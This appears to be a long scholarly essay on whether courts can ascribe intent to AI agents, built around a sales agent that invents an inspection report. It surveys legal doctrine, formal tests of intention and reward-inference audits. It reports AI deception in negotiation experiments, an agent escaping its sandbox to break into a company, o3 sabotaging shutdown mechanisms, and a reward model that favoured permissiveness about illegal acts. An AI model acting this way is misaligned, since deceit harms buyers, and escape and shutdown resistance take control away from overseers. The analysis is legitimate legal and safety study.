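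Erin Sheley's objection is more troublesome in practice. Writing about corporations, she argued that jurors learn which outward signs go with which states of mind from dealing with people, so their intuitions are unreliable when the defendant isn't a person. The problem is probably worse with language models, which have learned to produce the signs themselves. A salesman who says "I looked at the file this morning" has usually looked at the file or is lying, but an AI agent may write the same sentence only because salesmen often do.

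O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the signs may differ between humans and machines, and they suggest rules designed for machines. Under one such rule, an AI system would "know" any information that someone put into it while it was working. They compare this to the existing rule that a corporation has notice of whatever is in its own records. The suggested rule is clear and easy to apply, but it gives a strange result for the agent that made an honest mistake. That agent had the inspection report, with one serial number, and the buyer's question, with another. Under the rule it knew both numbers, and a court might well conclude that it knew the report concerned a different machine, although a human clerk who misread the same page would not have known. A legislature could reasonably want dealers to be liable for such errors, but a rule that treats them as cases of knowledge would impose something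 close to strict liability.

### Intentional for one purpose and not for another

Gervais and Nay extend the practical argument by treating legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility that serves different purposes in different fields. In contract law it separates binding promises from banter, in criminal law it distinguishes degrees of blame, and in tort it can lead to wider liability and punitive damages. US statutes on electronic transactions already recognise contracts that software makes without human review, and the decision to deploy the software supplies the intention. A court should therefore ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the rule it is applying.

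They propose five factors that should make courts more willing to ascribe intent to an AI system. The first two are whether the system chose its own methods under a broad instruction and whether it kept pursuing an objective despite obstacles, as they saw agents do in their own experiments. The third is whether the developer designed the system to win users' trust. The fourth is opacity, because when even the designers can't reconstruct why a system acted as it did, requiring proof of specific human intent may leave nobody accountable. The fifth is whether the system is used in a field such as finance or healthcare, or by children or other vulnerable people.

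Only the factors about methods and persistence give much evidence of what the system was aiming at. An agent that invents inspections and one that misreads serial numbers may sound equally trustworthy, be equally opaque, and work for the same dealer in the same trade. Counting opacity as a factor also makes unexplained conduct easier to treat as intentional, although an unexplained sentence could just as well be an accident. Gervais and Nay have a good reason to include opacity, since the company controls the system and the victim does not. They suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against a defendant who cannot explain its own system. But that is an argument about who should bear the burden of proof, and it doesn't show that the conduct was deliberate. In tort, a finding of intent can bring punitive damages that a dealer with a careless agent may not deserve.

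Gervais and Nay would answer that their factors justify ascribing intent for a particular purpose and were never meant to establish it as a fact about the machine, so a system could meet the threshold in tort without meeting it in criminal law. This is consistent, but it makes the finding of intent less important to the case for liability. If the court has already decided on other grounds that the dealer should pay, it could follow Ayres and Balkin and hold the dealer to an objective standard without first ascribing intent to the system.

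Another objection to Gervais and Nay is that ascribing intent to software in effect makes it a legal person. They reply that personhood has consequences throughout the law, whereas a finding of intent applies to one doctrine at a time, gives the system no right to sue or own property, and leaves a human or company as the defendant. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a US appeals court treated the output of a recommendation algorithm as TikTok's own expressive conduct without giving the algorithm legal standing. Gervais and Nay reject proposals to convict AI systems of crimes because nobody can punish, deter or shame such a system, and its costs fall on its developer or deployer anyway.

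O'Keefe and colleagues would go a little further and place legal duties on AI agents themselves, which they think the law can do without making the agents persons. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

Gervais and Nay support their position with an older model, the law of animals. Animals pursue goals and adapt to circumstances, yet courts do not ask what a dog intended. They hold its keeper strictly liable if the dog had a dangerous propensity and the keeper knew of it. Much the same rule could apply to the sales agent. The dealer would be liable if the agent had a disposition to invent inspections and the dealer knew of it, perhaps from earlier buyers' complaints. The buyer would still have to prove that the disposition existed, but no one would have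 to decide whether it amounts to an intention to deceive.

### From the system's aims to a human's fault

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, treat an AI system's aims as evidence about people. They propose that courts examine three observable features of a system: how far it pursues goals, as a proxy for intent; how it predicts outcomes, as a proxy for foresight; and what safeguards it has, as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then add these findings to a causal diagram linking the system to its developer, any company that fine-tuned it, its deployer and its user, and divide culpability among those parties.

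They illustrate the need for this with a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many legitimate uses. Both can argue that the infringement was not theirs because the system acted autonomously.

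In the machinery dealer's case, the method would be to trace the agent's strong pursuit of sales to the choices behind it. Perhaps the dealer fine-tuned the agent only on conversations that ended in a sale and never connected it to the inspection records. Those facts about the dealer could support a finding of negligence or recklessness.

The system's aims are weaker evidence of what a human intended. Models can learn aims that nobody wanted, as in reward hacking, so a dealer who wanted an honest agent may get a deceptive one. A dealer who wanted a dishonest agent might also fail to get it. Evidence about safeguards is a more reliable guide to intention, because people choose safeguards deliberately and leave records of their choices.

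In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that even unwanted behaviour can be traced to human intentions. A machine-learning system cannot learn until somebody specifies what it should optimise. The developer then selects data and refines the model, the deployer chooses its setting and safeguards, and the user writes the prompt. After deployment, somebody has a continuing duty to watch for harm and correct it. Hilbert describes the output as a composite of these layers of intent. It would no longer be traceable to human intentions only if a system could replace its own objective with one not derived from any human input, and Hilbert holds that no existing system can.

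One of Hilbert's examples is an AI agent whose operators had disabled its safety controls to measure how well it could attack computer systems. It escaped its test environment and broke into an unrelated company's systems to score higher, taking roughly 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. Nobody had told it to attack that company. Hilbert thinks this increases the operators' responsibility, because the agent was pursuing the goal they had given it.

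But intending that a system score well is very different from intending that it break into a particular company, and deceit requires an intention closer to the second. Hilbert grades culpability by how specific each person's intention was. The maker of a one-sided die knows which face will come up, while the maker of an ordinary die chooses only the range of outcomes and is responsible for the bad ones according to what it knew or should have known. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. On this account, most developers and deployers would be reckless or negligent at worst, and the buyer would have a deceit claim only if someone had deliberately made the model favour the harmful outcome.

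Hilbert also relies on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their chosen ends. This principle would seem to make the lie intentional, because it was the dealer's means to a sale. But the agent, if anyone, chose the lie, so a court could apply the principle to the dealer only by imputing the agent's choice to the dealer. The court would then have to decide whether the agent can choose means in a sense the law recognises, which is the sort of question Hilbert's approach was supposed to avoid.

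### How far the comparison with companies goes

Almost everyone who favours ascription points to companies, which courts convict of crimes that require intent even though companies have no minds. The US Supreme Court approved this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), when it extended to criminal law the principle that employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Mukherjee and Chang find an older precedent in Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund that the master had set aside. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but only up to the fund's value for other deals connected with it.

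These examples show that the law can hold an entity responsible without first settling what it is. They help less with the sales agent, because a company's intent usually comes from an employee. If a salesman lies about an inspection, the court imputes his intention to the dealer. Courts can also combine what several employees know. Suppose a mechanic knew that nobody had inspected the machine, while a manager knew that the agent was telling buyers it had passed. Neither knew that the dealer was making a false statement, but the dealer arguably did, because it is treated as knowing what both of them knew.

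In the case of the used machine, the mechanic may have known about the missing inspection, but no employee knew what the agent had written, so there is no other employee's knowledge to combine with the mechanic's. A court could treat the agent as another employee, but it would have to ascribe a state of mind to the agent and then impute that state to the dealer, whereas company law requires only the second of these fictions. Under the rule about a company's own records, the dealer may be treated as having notice that no inspection took place, but deceit requires actual knowledge or indifference to the truth, and an unread file doesn't establish either.

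Some theories of corporate fault do not depend on any one employee's thoughts. William Laufer, whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite, describes rules under which a company is at fault if its culture encourages wrongdoing, or if it fails to correct an offence after discovering it. A dealer that celebrated its agent's sales figures and ignored complaints about inspections would fit both descriptions. Mihailis Diamantis would let the judge or jury consider all the circumstances, treat the company as a single agent, and infer whichever state of mind seems most likely. O'Keefe and colleagues model their proposal for AI systems on Diamantis's approach. It is the easiest of these theories to apply to AI because it never required an employee who had the relevant thought, but it depends on the same intuitions that Sheley distrusts.

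An AI agent's intent would often fail to separate blameworthy deployers from blameless ones, whereas defenders of corporate intent say that corporate intent does separate blameworthy companies from blameless ones. Two dealers might rent the same model, give it the same instructions and take the same care, and one dealer's agent might lie while the other's misreads a number. Their customers would have different grievances, but neither dealer would have behaved worse than the other. The distinction between lying and error could matter more for developers, because a model that deceives and a model that makes mistakes may reflect different training decisions.

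Punishment also works differently for AI agents than for companies. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that penalties deter companies through the people in them, who fear prison, lawsuits and angry shareholders. An AI agent with its own goals might respond to losing money or computing power, and some scholars want to give such agents property so that they have something to lose. Nobody yet knows whether this would influence an agent's behaviour. The machinery dealer's agent has no assets, so the dealer or the developer would have to satisfy any order against it.

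### Laws that deny AI systems a mind

Some American legislators want to settle part of this debate by statute. According to AI Frontiers, twelve states have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal status or consciousness. Four have enacted laws that ban AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Idaho's law, as quoted by Mukherjee and Chang, provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood". In Tennessee's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, "person" no longer includes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware or "any type of machine".

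Several newer bills make claims about whether AI systems are conscious. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and forbid anyone to consider them to have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The bill was still pending in June 2026. A Missouri House committee approved a bill with nearly identical wording by ten votes to none. Wisconsin's version, which would also have barred AI systems from marrying, did not become law. The Oklahoma House passed a bill against AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no enactment as of its last recorded action in April.

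The Ohio bill mentions intentional wrongdoing by users and owners, but not intent in AI systems. A Missouri Senate bill comes closer to denying that AI systems can have intent. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) reports that it would declare them incapable of bearing fault or liability. A ban on personhood would not affect the proposals of Gervais and Nay, which do not make the system a person. A declaration that AI systems are not conscious could have more effect. O'Keefe and colleagues' functional intentions don't require consciousness, but the *Model Penal Code* defines purpose as a "conscious object" and knowledge as awareness. A court bound by the Ohio bill would find it hard to apply those definitions to an AI agent, and a dealer's lawyer could argue that intention is one of the "similar traits of living beings".

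That would be an odd outcome for the bills' supporters, many of whom want to stop companies from blaming their software. Oklahoma's sponsor spoke of companies shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). If the agent cannot have an intention, a buyer loses one way of proving that the dealer committed deceit. The Ohio bill makes up for this with a separate clause that makes the owner or user who directed or employed an AI system responsible for harm from its output. The clause has no state-of-mind requirement, so the buyer would not have to prove what the agent intended.

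Critics object mainly that the bills are permanent. The Regulatory Review points out that none of them expires or provides for scientific review, although researchers still disagree about whether AI systems could become conscious. It suggests that legislators could keep the ban but require its renewal after ten years. AI Frontiers adds that the laws change little now, because AI systems already lack rights and duties, and mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June.

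The Ohio bill would also prevent owners and developers from avoiding or reducing liability merely by calling a system "aligned," "ethically trained," or "value locked." The owner would have to demonstrate adequate safety features and risk controls. A dealer could still tell the court that its agent came from a developer known for honest models, but the dealer would also have to show what it had done to stop the agent from inventing an inspection.

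## Defining intention and values so that they can be tested

A court willing to attribute an intention to the machinery dealer's sales agent would still need to know what evidence could show that the agent had one. The accusation "the agent is dishonest" is too vague to test, because it leaves unclear what the agent is dishonest about and what evidence would disprove the accusation. It also leaves unclear which agent is meant, since the same model may work for hundreds of dealers.

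A testable definition must specify what has the state, what the state is about, and which observations would count against it. The following claim meets all three requirements: "With the instructions it had in March, this dealer's agent tells hesitant buyers about an inspection when the file shows none." An expert could recreate the situation two hundred times, and if the agent admitted every time that it had no record, few people would still believe the claim. But the claim only describes a disposition. It could be true of an agent that lies to make sales or of one that repeats a phrase sellers often use, and the expert needs a definition of intention to tell them apart.

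### Intention as a plan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. A deceit claim is mainly about a further intention, because the buyer alleges that the seller mentioned the inspection to make him act. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts from intentions for the future and treats them as parts of partly worked-out plans. According to his later paper *Rational Planning Agency*, someone with a plan treats a practical question as settled, looks for means, rules out options that don't fit, and acts accordingly. A desire doesn't involve this commitment, since a dealer can want to sell a machine while still deciding whether to sell it.

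If the sales agent had planned to deceive the buyer, its later messages should show it. If the buyer asked for the certificate, the agent would avoid sending it, perhaps by replying that the workshop has the only copy, and it would keep to that story twenty messages later. An agent that had misread a serial number would send the certificate, and the buyer would see that it belonged to another machine.

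*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned Bratman's ideas into a formal specification for artificial agents by stating the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. A tester could check whether an agent gives up its goal under those conditions and no others. This test works best for long tasks. People also act intentionally without planning to, as when they wave an arm, and a salesman can lie on the spur of the moment, so the lack of a plan would not clear an agent of deceit.

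Gervais and Nay tested an AI agent for persistence by asking it to build a REST API server with authentication, a program that checks who sent a request before answering it. Over fifty trials, they obstructed the work with missing software components, file permission errors, network conflicts and corrupted configuration files, in varying order and severity. The agent rarely repeated a command that had failed. It changed tactics, and sometimes switched to another programming language. It did not always finish, but it never replaced the task with an easier one. It succeeded more often with all four kinds of failure at once than with mild ones, apparently because the worst conditions forced it to abandon an approach instead of patching it.

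Criminal courts treat persistence towards an aim despite obstacles as evidence of purpose, and Gervais and Nay think the results satisfy that test. The results are good evidence that the agent organised its behaviour around a goal. But the prompt had stated that goal, and nothing in the study's design gave the agent a reason to prefer another, so the results don't distinguish an agent with its own aim from one that does whatever its prompt tells it. This distinction may not matter for many legal purposes, since an employee who builds a server because the boss asked for one still intends to build it. It matters to the machinery buyer because the dealer never told the agent to deceive anyone.

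Their other experiment is closer to the buyer's problem. Two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times without a script. One was instructed to minimise cost and obtain the source code, the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in agreement, but the agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. They seem to have chosen deception as a means to a goal that somebody else had given them. However, human negotiators constantly claim to have reached the limit of their budget, so a model trained on human text might make the same claim simply because it is conventional. A tester would need to know whether the agents would still have made the false claims when they had nothing to gain.

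With minimal human steering, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran both experiments and did the initial evaluation. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of how much AI systems do on their own. This also means an AI system made the initial judgment about whether a goal had changed.

### Whether the agent would have chosen otherwise

Under the definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this definition and applies it to AI systems. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't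 light the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

The formal version uses a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from the agent's decision to its outcomes and from some of those outcomes to the agent's utility. Utility is a number for how well things turn out by the agent's own standards. For a simple choice between lying and telling the truth, the agent intends an outcome O of its lie if:

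E[U | lie] ≤ E[U | truth, with O held at the value the lie would give it]

Here E[U] is the utility the agent expects, averaged over circumstances it can't control. A minimality condition excludes any outcome if the inequality holds without it, which keeps irrelevant side effects off the list of intended outcomes. If an agent has several reasons for acting, the inequality may hold only when several outcomes are held fixed together, and the agent then intends all of them.

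Suppose the sales agent's utility is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. Out of every ten customers, it expects three to buy whatever it writes, five to buy only if they believe an inspection took place, and two not to buy at all. Its expected utility is then 0.8 if it lies about the inspection and 0.3 if it tells the truth.

| Outcome held fixed | Expected utility of telling the truth | Does the agent intend it? |
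|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | |
| The sale | 0.8 | Yes, as its aim |
| The buyer's belief in an inspection | 0.8 | Yes, as a means to the sale |
| The buyer's repair bill | 0.3 | No, it is a side effect |

Telling the truth would serve the agent as well as lying if it were certain to make the same sales anyway, or if buyers would believe in the inspection whatever it wrote. Holding the repair bill fixed gains the agent nothing, because the bill doesn't affect its utility. The agent also doesn't intentionally cause a sale to the three buyers who would have bought anyway. Deceit law reaches a similar result for a different reason, which is that those buyers did not rely on the lie.

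Deceit requires an intention that the buyer believe a false statement and act on it. The agent doesn't have to want the buyer to lose money. A crime that required an intention to cause loss would be harder to prove under Ward and colleagues' definition, which covers only direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome for its own sake or as a means. They cite Hal Ashton, who drew up requirements for a legal definition of intent in algorithms and thinks side effects can count too. For example, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the deaths on board. Under the Restatement's test of substantial certainty, the agent would likewise intend the repair bill if it had predicted the breakdown.

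An honest salesperson also wants buyers to believe the machine was inspected and to buy it, and an agent that has misread a serial number may want the same. The calculation can give the same result for them as for the liar, because it leaves out whether the agent believed its own statement. The buyer has to prove separately what the agent believed.

An expert could investigate both points by changing the situation. The expert could tell the agent that the buyer has already paid and only wants the information for his records. An agent that lied to make the sale would then have no reason to lie. One that misread the serial number should make the same mistake again, and one that was repeating a stock phrase would probably repeat it. The expert could also add a clear note to the file that nobody has inspected this machine. The mistaken agent should then correct itself, while the deceiving agent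 should keep lying.

Ward and colleagues define intention behaviourally, so the tester does not need to know the agent's utility. The tester fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They prove that this test gives the same answer as the utility-based definition if the agent always makes the best available choice, however the situation changes, and switches only when it gains by switching. They argue that GPT-4 came close enough to meeting these conditions, but concede that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

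The definition can also show that a supposed intention is absent. Researchers trained an AI agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Under the definition, it had not intended to get the coin. A similar agent trained with coins in many different places did change course.

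The results for GPT-4 were harder to interpret. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had been trying to get the user to medical help. In another test, it translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives.

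Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised their purpose from the start, and the mention of C-4 led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, in which case the intention may have been real. In both cases the extra sentence did more than settle the outcome, which was all it was meant to do. The dealer's expert could face the same problem. "The buyer has already paid" might turn a sales conversation into an after-sales one, in which the agent checks the records more carefully for reasons unrelated to honesty.

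The answer also depends on how the expert draws the diagram. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone diverts it onto a loop, where it hits one man and stops. If the diagram has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverted the trolley counts as intending the collision but not the death, whereas if one variable covers both, that person counts as intending the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the single variable if the person cannot imagine one happening without the other.

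The dealer's expert could try something similar by drawing one arrow from the agent's sentence to the buyer's reassurance and another from the sentence to the buyer's false belief. If the reassurance alone led to the sale, the false belief would be a side effect. The buyer's expert would answer that an inspection can't reassure anyone who doesn't believe it happened.

Whether an agent intended a result also depends on which alternative its action is compared with. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead. In a deceit claim, the obvious alternative to the agent's lie is the truthful answer. But an expert who compared the lie with a discount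 that would have sold the machine just as often could conclude that the agent intended only to get the full price.

### The Functional Intentionality Test

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a Functional Intentionality Test. An evaluator gives a system 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions instead of asking whether it intended a particular outcome.

| Dimension | What the evaluator looks for | Example score |
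|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Behaviour organised around a stable objective | 4 |
| Foresight | Anticipation of later consequences | 3 |
| Volition | Action on its own initiative, beyond the prompt | 3 |
| Temporal commitment | Persistence over time and after interruptions | 2 |
| Coherence | Steps and explanations that fit together as means to an end | 3 |

The average score determines the level. An average below 1.0 is level 0, and levels 1 to 4 start at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. The example scores add up to 15, which gives an average of 3.0 and puts the system at level 3. If another evaluator scored it one point lower on any one dimension, the average would be 2.8 and the system would be at level 2.

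That point could matter in practice. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that if a system that drafts contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, the lawyer should have to approve key clauses. Weighting the dimensions equally is also questionable, because a system with 4 points on every other dimension and none for foresight would average 3.2 and reach level 3 without anticipating any consequence of its actions. Foresight would matter a great deal to a court deciding whether there was knowledge or recklessness.

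Chiappetta and Mahari present the test as a proposal, not a validated benchmark. They say the cut-offs are provisional and the reliability of human scoring is unresolved, and they warn that a system might perform differently under evaluation than in use.

Even a validated score would not help the machinery buyer much, because it would measure how closely the agent resembles an intentional actor, not what the agent intends. Two agents could both score 3.4 even if one worked patiently to inform buyers and the other to deceive them. The test is meant for deciding how much supervision a system needs, and Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that developers can lower the score by restricting memory, planning or independent action. A dealer might lower its agent's score for temporal commitment by deleting the agent's memory of earlier conversations, but the agent could still invent inspections for each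 new buyer.

### Values and hindsight

A value is broader than an intention because it influences choices in many situations. The causal approach suggests a way to test claims about values. Suppose the sales agent's utility function includes a penalty for making a false statement. Lying raises its expected utility from sales by 0.5, so it will tell the truth if the penalty is more than 0.5 and lie if it is less. "The agent values honesty" then becomes a claim about how much expected utility the agent will give up to avoid a false statement. An agent could pass every test in which a lie would gain it 0.1 and still lie when the gain was larger. A law that required "a strong motivation to obey the law", as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would need to specify which gains from breaking the law the system must forgo.

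Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that human intentions and values can be defined well enough. Alignment usually means making AI systems act in accordance with them. But a person's intention might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. Because people can choose among these after something goes wrong, they can describe almost any harm as unintended and therefore call it misalignment.

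The machinery dealer might have told its agent to be honest and to close as many sales as possible. Once a buyer complains, the dealer can claim that it always wanted honesty and that the model was misaligned. If nobody had complained, the dealer might have been content with the sales.

Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, much as negligence law judges conduct by what was knowable at the time. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People might reasonably have called the system aligned with the intentions of its day. Under a standard based on consequences, it would count as misaligned in retrospect if Transformers later contributed to severe harm.

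This argument is about what humans intended, but an expert who models the agent's own intention faces a similar temptation. The expert already knows that the buyer lost money, and can choose the variables and the alternative action that produce the answer a client wants. A court could reduce this risk by making both sides commit to the diagram, the comparison and the threshold before anyone tests the agent.

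Großmann also argues that human values conflict, differ between people and change over time, partly under the influence of AI systems. Even removing bias from a model requires contested choices. One group of researchers had to decide which associations were harmful stereotypes, and removed the one between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Officials who apply the US requirement of ideological neutrality face the same kind of decision. Other scholars propose aligning AI with principles that emerge from a fair process, but Großmann replies that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process.

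That reply is a bigger problem for a general theory of alignment than for law, because courts routinely apply contested standards once a legislature has chosen them. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. "Do not claim an inspection unless the file contains a certificate" is one such objective, and it can be tested without a theory of human values. His objection is much stronger against a requirement that a model be "neutral" or "aligned".

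### Which part of the system holds the disposition

The accusation against the sales agent also has to identify which entity it is against. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that an AI agent's goals come from its training, the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment in which it works. The goals may therefore belong to the model's weights, one running copy, a single conversation, or a group of copies working together. They note that Anthropic aligns Claude, but it is unclear whether "Claude" means the base model, each fine-tuned version or each conversation. California's SB 53 includes a reporting rule for models that deceive their developers, but it leaves the same question open.

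Arbel and colleagues think the law should draw the boundaries between agents according to their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are happy whenever either of them succeeds, the law should treat them as a single agent and punish both.

To show that this matters for AI, Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the researchers told it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers added that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models treat a copy's survival as their own survival.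 The changes in wording could also have affected the models for other reasons, as in the C-4 test.

They need a single answer because they want the law to penalise AI agents directly. A buyer who sues the dealer or the developer can choose the unit that fits the claim.

| Unit | State it might have | Claim for which it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | A tendency to invent reassuring facts for many different deployers | Defective design, against the developer |
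| The model with the dealer's instructions and files | A tendency to invent inspections in this job | Recklessness or negligence, against the dealer |
| A single conversation | An intention to deceive this buyer | Deceit, if a court imputes the intention to the dealer |

An expert can look for the source of a tendency by changing the model or the instructions and keeping the other fixed. If the same model invents inspections under other dealers' instructions, the weights are the likely source. If a different model does so under this dealer's instructions, the instructions are the likely source. The behaviour may also appear only when this model and these instructions are combined, in which case the developer and the dealer can each truthfully report that their own part works well elsewhere. The expert would need the weights and instructions that were in use when the buyer dealt with the system,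 because either company may have changed its part since then.

The conversation may involve more than one agent. Suppose the sales agent asks a second agent to search the dealer's files. The second agent finds no record of an inspection but reports only that it has checked the files, and the sales agent then tells the buyer that the machine passed inspection. Only the second agent had the information that no inspection was on record, and it never wrote to the buyer. A court could combine the two agents' information, as it can combine what a company's employees know, but it would first have to decide that the two agents count as one.

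## What behavioural tests can prove

An expert with a testable claim about the machinery dealer's agent will probably begin with a behavioural test, which examines only a system's outputs and actions on chosen inputs. The expert poses as a hesitant buyer, asks about a machine that has no inspection on file, and reads the reply. If the agent invents an inspection even once, the test has proved that it can. If it never does, the result is harder to interpret, because the test may not have included the conditions under which the agent would lie.

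Part of the difficulty is that a sample of tests can miss rare violations. If the agent invents an inspection in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the violation rate after n clean tests. Ten thousand clean tests therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 invented inspections in ten million conversations. The expert would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

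The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Two hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than one test. The situation that matters may also be rare. If one conversation in a hundred involves a hesitant buyer and an empty file, ten thousand randomly chosen conversations include only about a hundred of that kind, and the bound for those buyers is about 3%. The expert can write more tests of that kind, but must first guess which situation matters. If the agent lies only when its instructions mention a missed sales target, it will pass every test that doesn't mention one.

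### Working back from conduct to goals

Even a perfect estimate of how often the agent lies would not show why it lies. In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and training finds behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goals, in the form of a reward function, from its behaviour. This problem has no single answer, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

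Suppose again that the agent weighs a sale, worth 1, against a penalty for a false statement. If it lies when a lie raises the chance of a sale by 0.5, the penalty could be anything below 0.5. The expert can narrow the range by testing smaller gains. If the agent lies for a gain of 0.3 but not for 0.2, the penalty is between 0.2 and 0.3. But this calculation assumes the agent wants sales. An agent that wanted friendly replies from buyers might behave the same way in every test, and so might one that copied human salespeople, who exaggerate most when a buyer hesitates.

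Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, accept this ambiguity and try to measure it. Their method spreads probability over a whole family of reward functions instead of picking one. They tried it on models whose real reward they knew, because they had trained the models themselves to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. For each prompt, they paired a text A from the trained model with a text B from the same model before that training. They assumed that a text's reward R is a weighted sum of its features, and that the probability of A being the better text is:

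P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(R(A) − R(B))))

Here α is a fixed scale. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a large difference gives a probability close to 0 or 1. The method starts with weights centred on zero, then uses Bayes' theorem to shift probability toward weights that make the observed pairs likely. It does this in five rounds, each starting from the result of the one before.

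For a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the range of plausible weights shrank in every round. Bou and colleagues then retrained the original model on the inferred reward. The first round's estimate led the model to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Later estimates reduced toxicity about as much as the real reward did. On a second task, helpfulness, the method identified the trained model's text in about 73% of pairs. Its estimates were also less certain for texts unlike those it had learned from, which would help an expert tell a court where an inference stops being reliable.

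If the true goal belongs to the assumed family, a narrow range shows that the data determine the weights closely. If it doesn't, the method can still produce a narrow range around the wrong answer. For example, a weighted sum would miss the goal "be honest unless the buyer is about to leave" if none of its features captured that condition. The experiments also used short passages and models of at most eight billion parameters. The method needs a copy of the model from before the training in question, which the developer has but the machinery buyer does not.

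*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) uses still more of the developer's records. Its system, Obj-Disco, takes copies of a model saved at intervals during training and the reward used in that training. It finds answers whose reward its current list of objectives doesn't explain well, and has a language model describe in plain words how those answers changed during training. It then picks the description that best accounts for the unexplained reward. Other language models check that a person could score answers against this description, and another check confirms that the scores follow a regular trend across the saved copies. The process repeats until the list reaches a chosen length.

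Models that Chen and colleagues trained on these lists consistently earned more than 90% of the reward that the original training had produced. In a case study of a publicly available reward model for helpfulness, the list included an objective that nobody had intended to reward, which was to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Obj-Disco found such a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials, while a simpler method that asked a language model for a list in one step never found any.

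It therefore missed the problem in 14 of 34 trials. In Chen and colleagues' example, the harmful objective had a weight of only 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific practical advice, so a list could reproduce most of the reward and still leave out the part a court cares about. People also had trouble recognising the objectives. When shown sample answers and four possible descriptions, they chose the right description 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

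If the dealer had rewarded its agent for closing sales and kept the intermediate copies, a search of this kind might list "mention reassuring facts about the machine's history" among the behaviours that training reinforced. That would be useful evidence against the dealer, who chose the training, but weaker evidence about the agent's aim in one conversation, because a model can pick up a rewarded phrase as a habit without using it to achieve anything.

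### What compliance under test identifies

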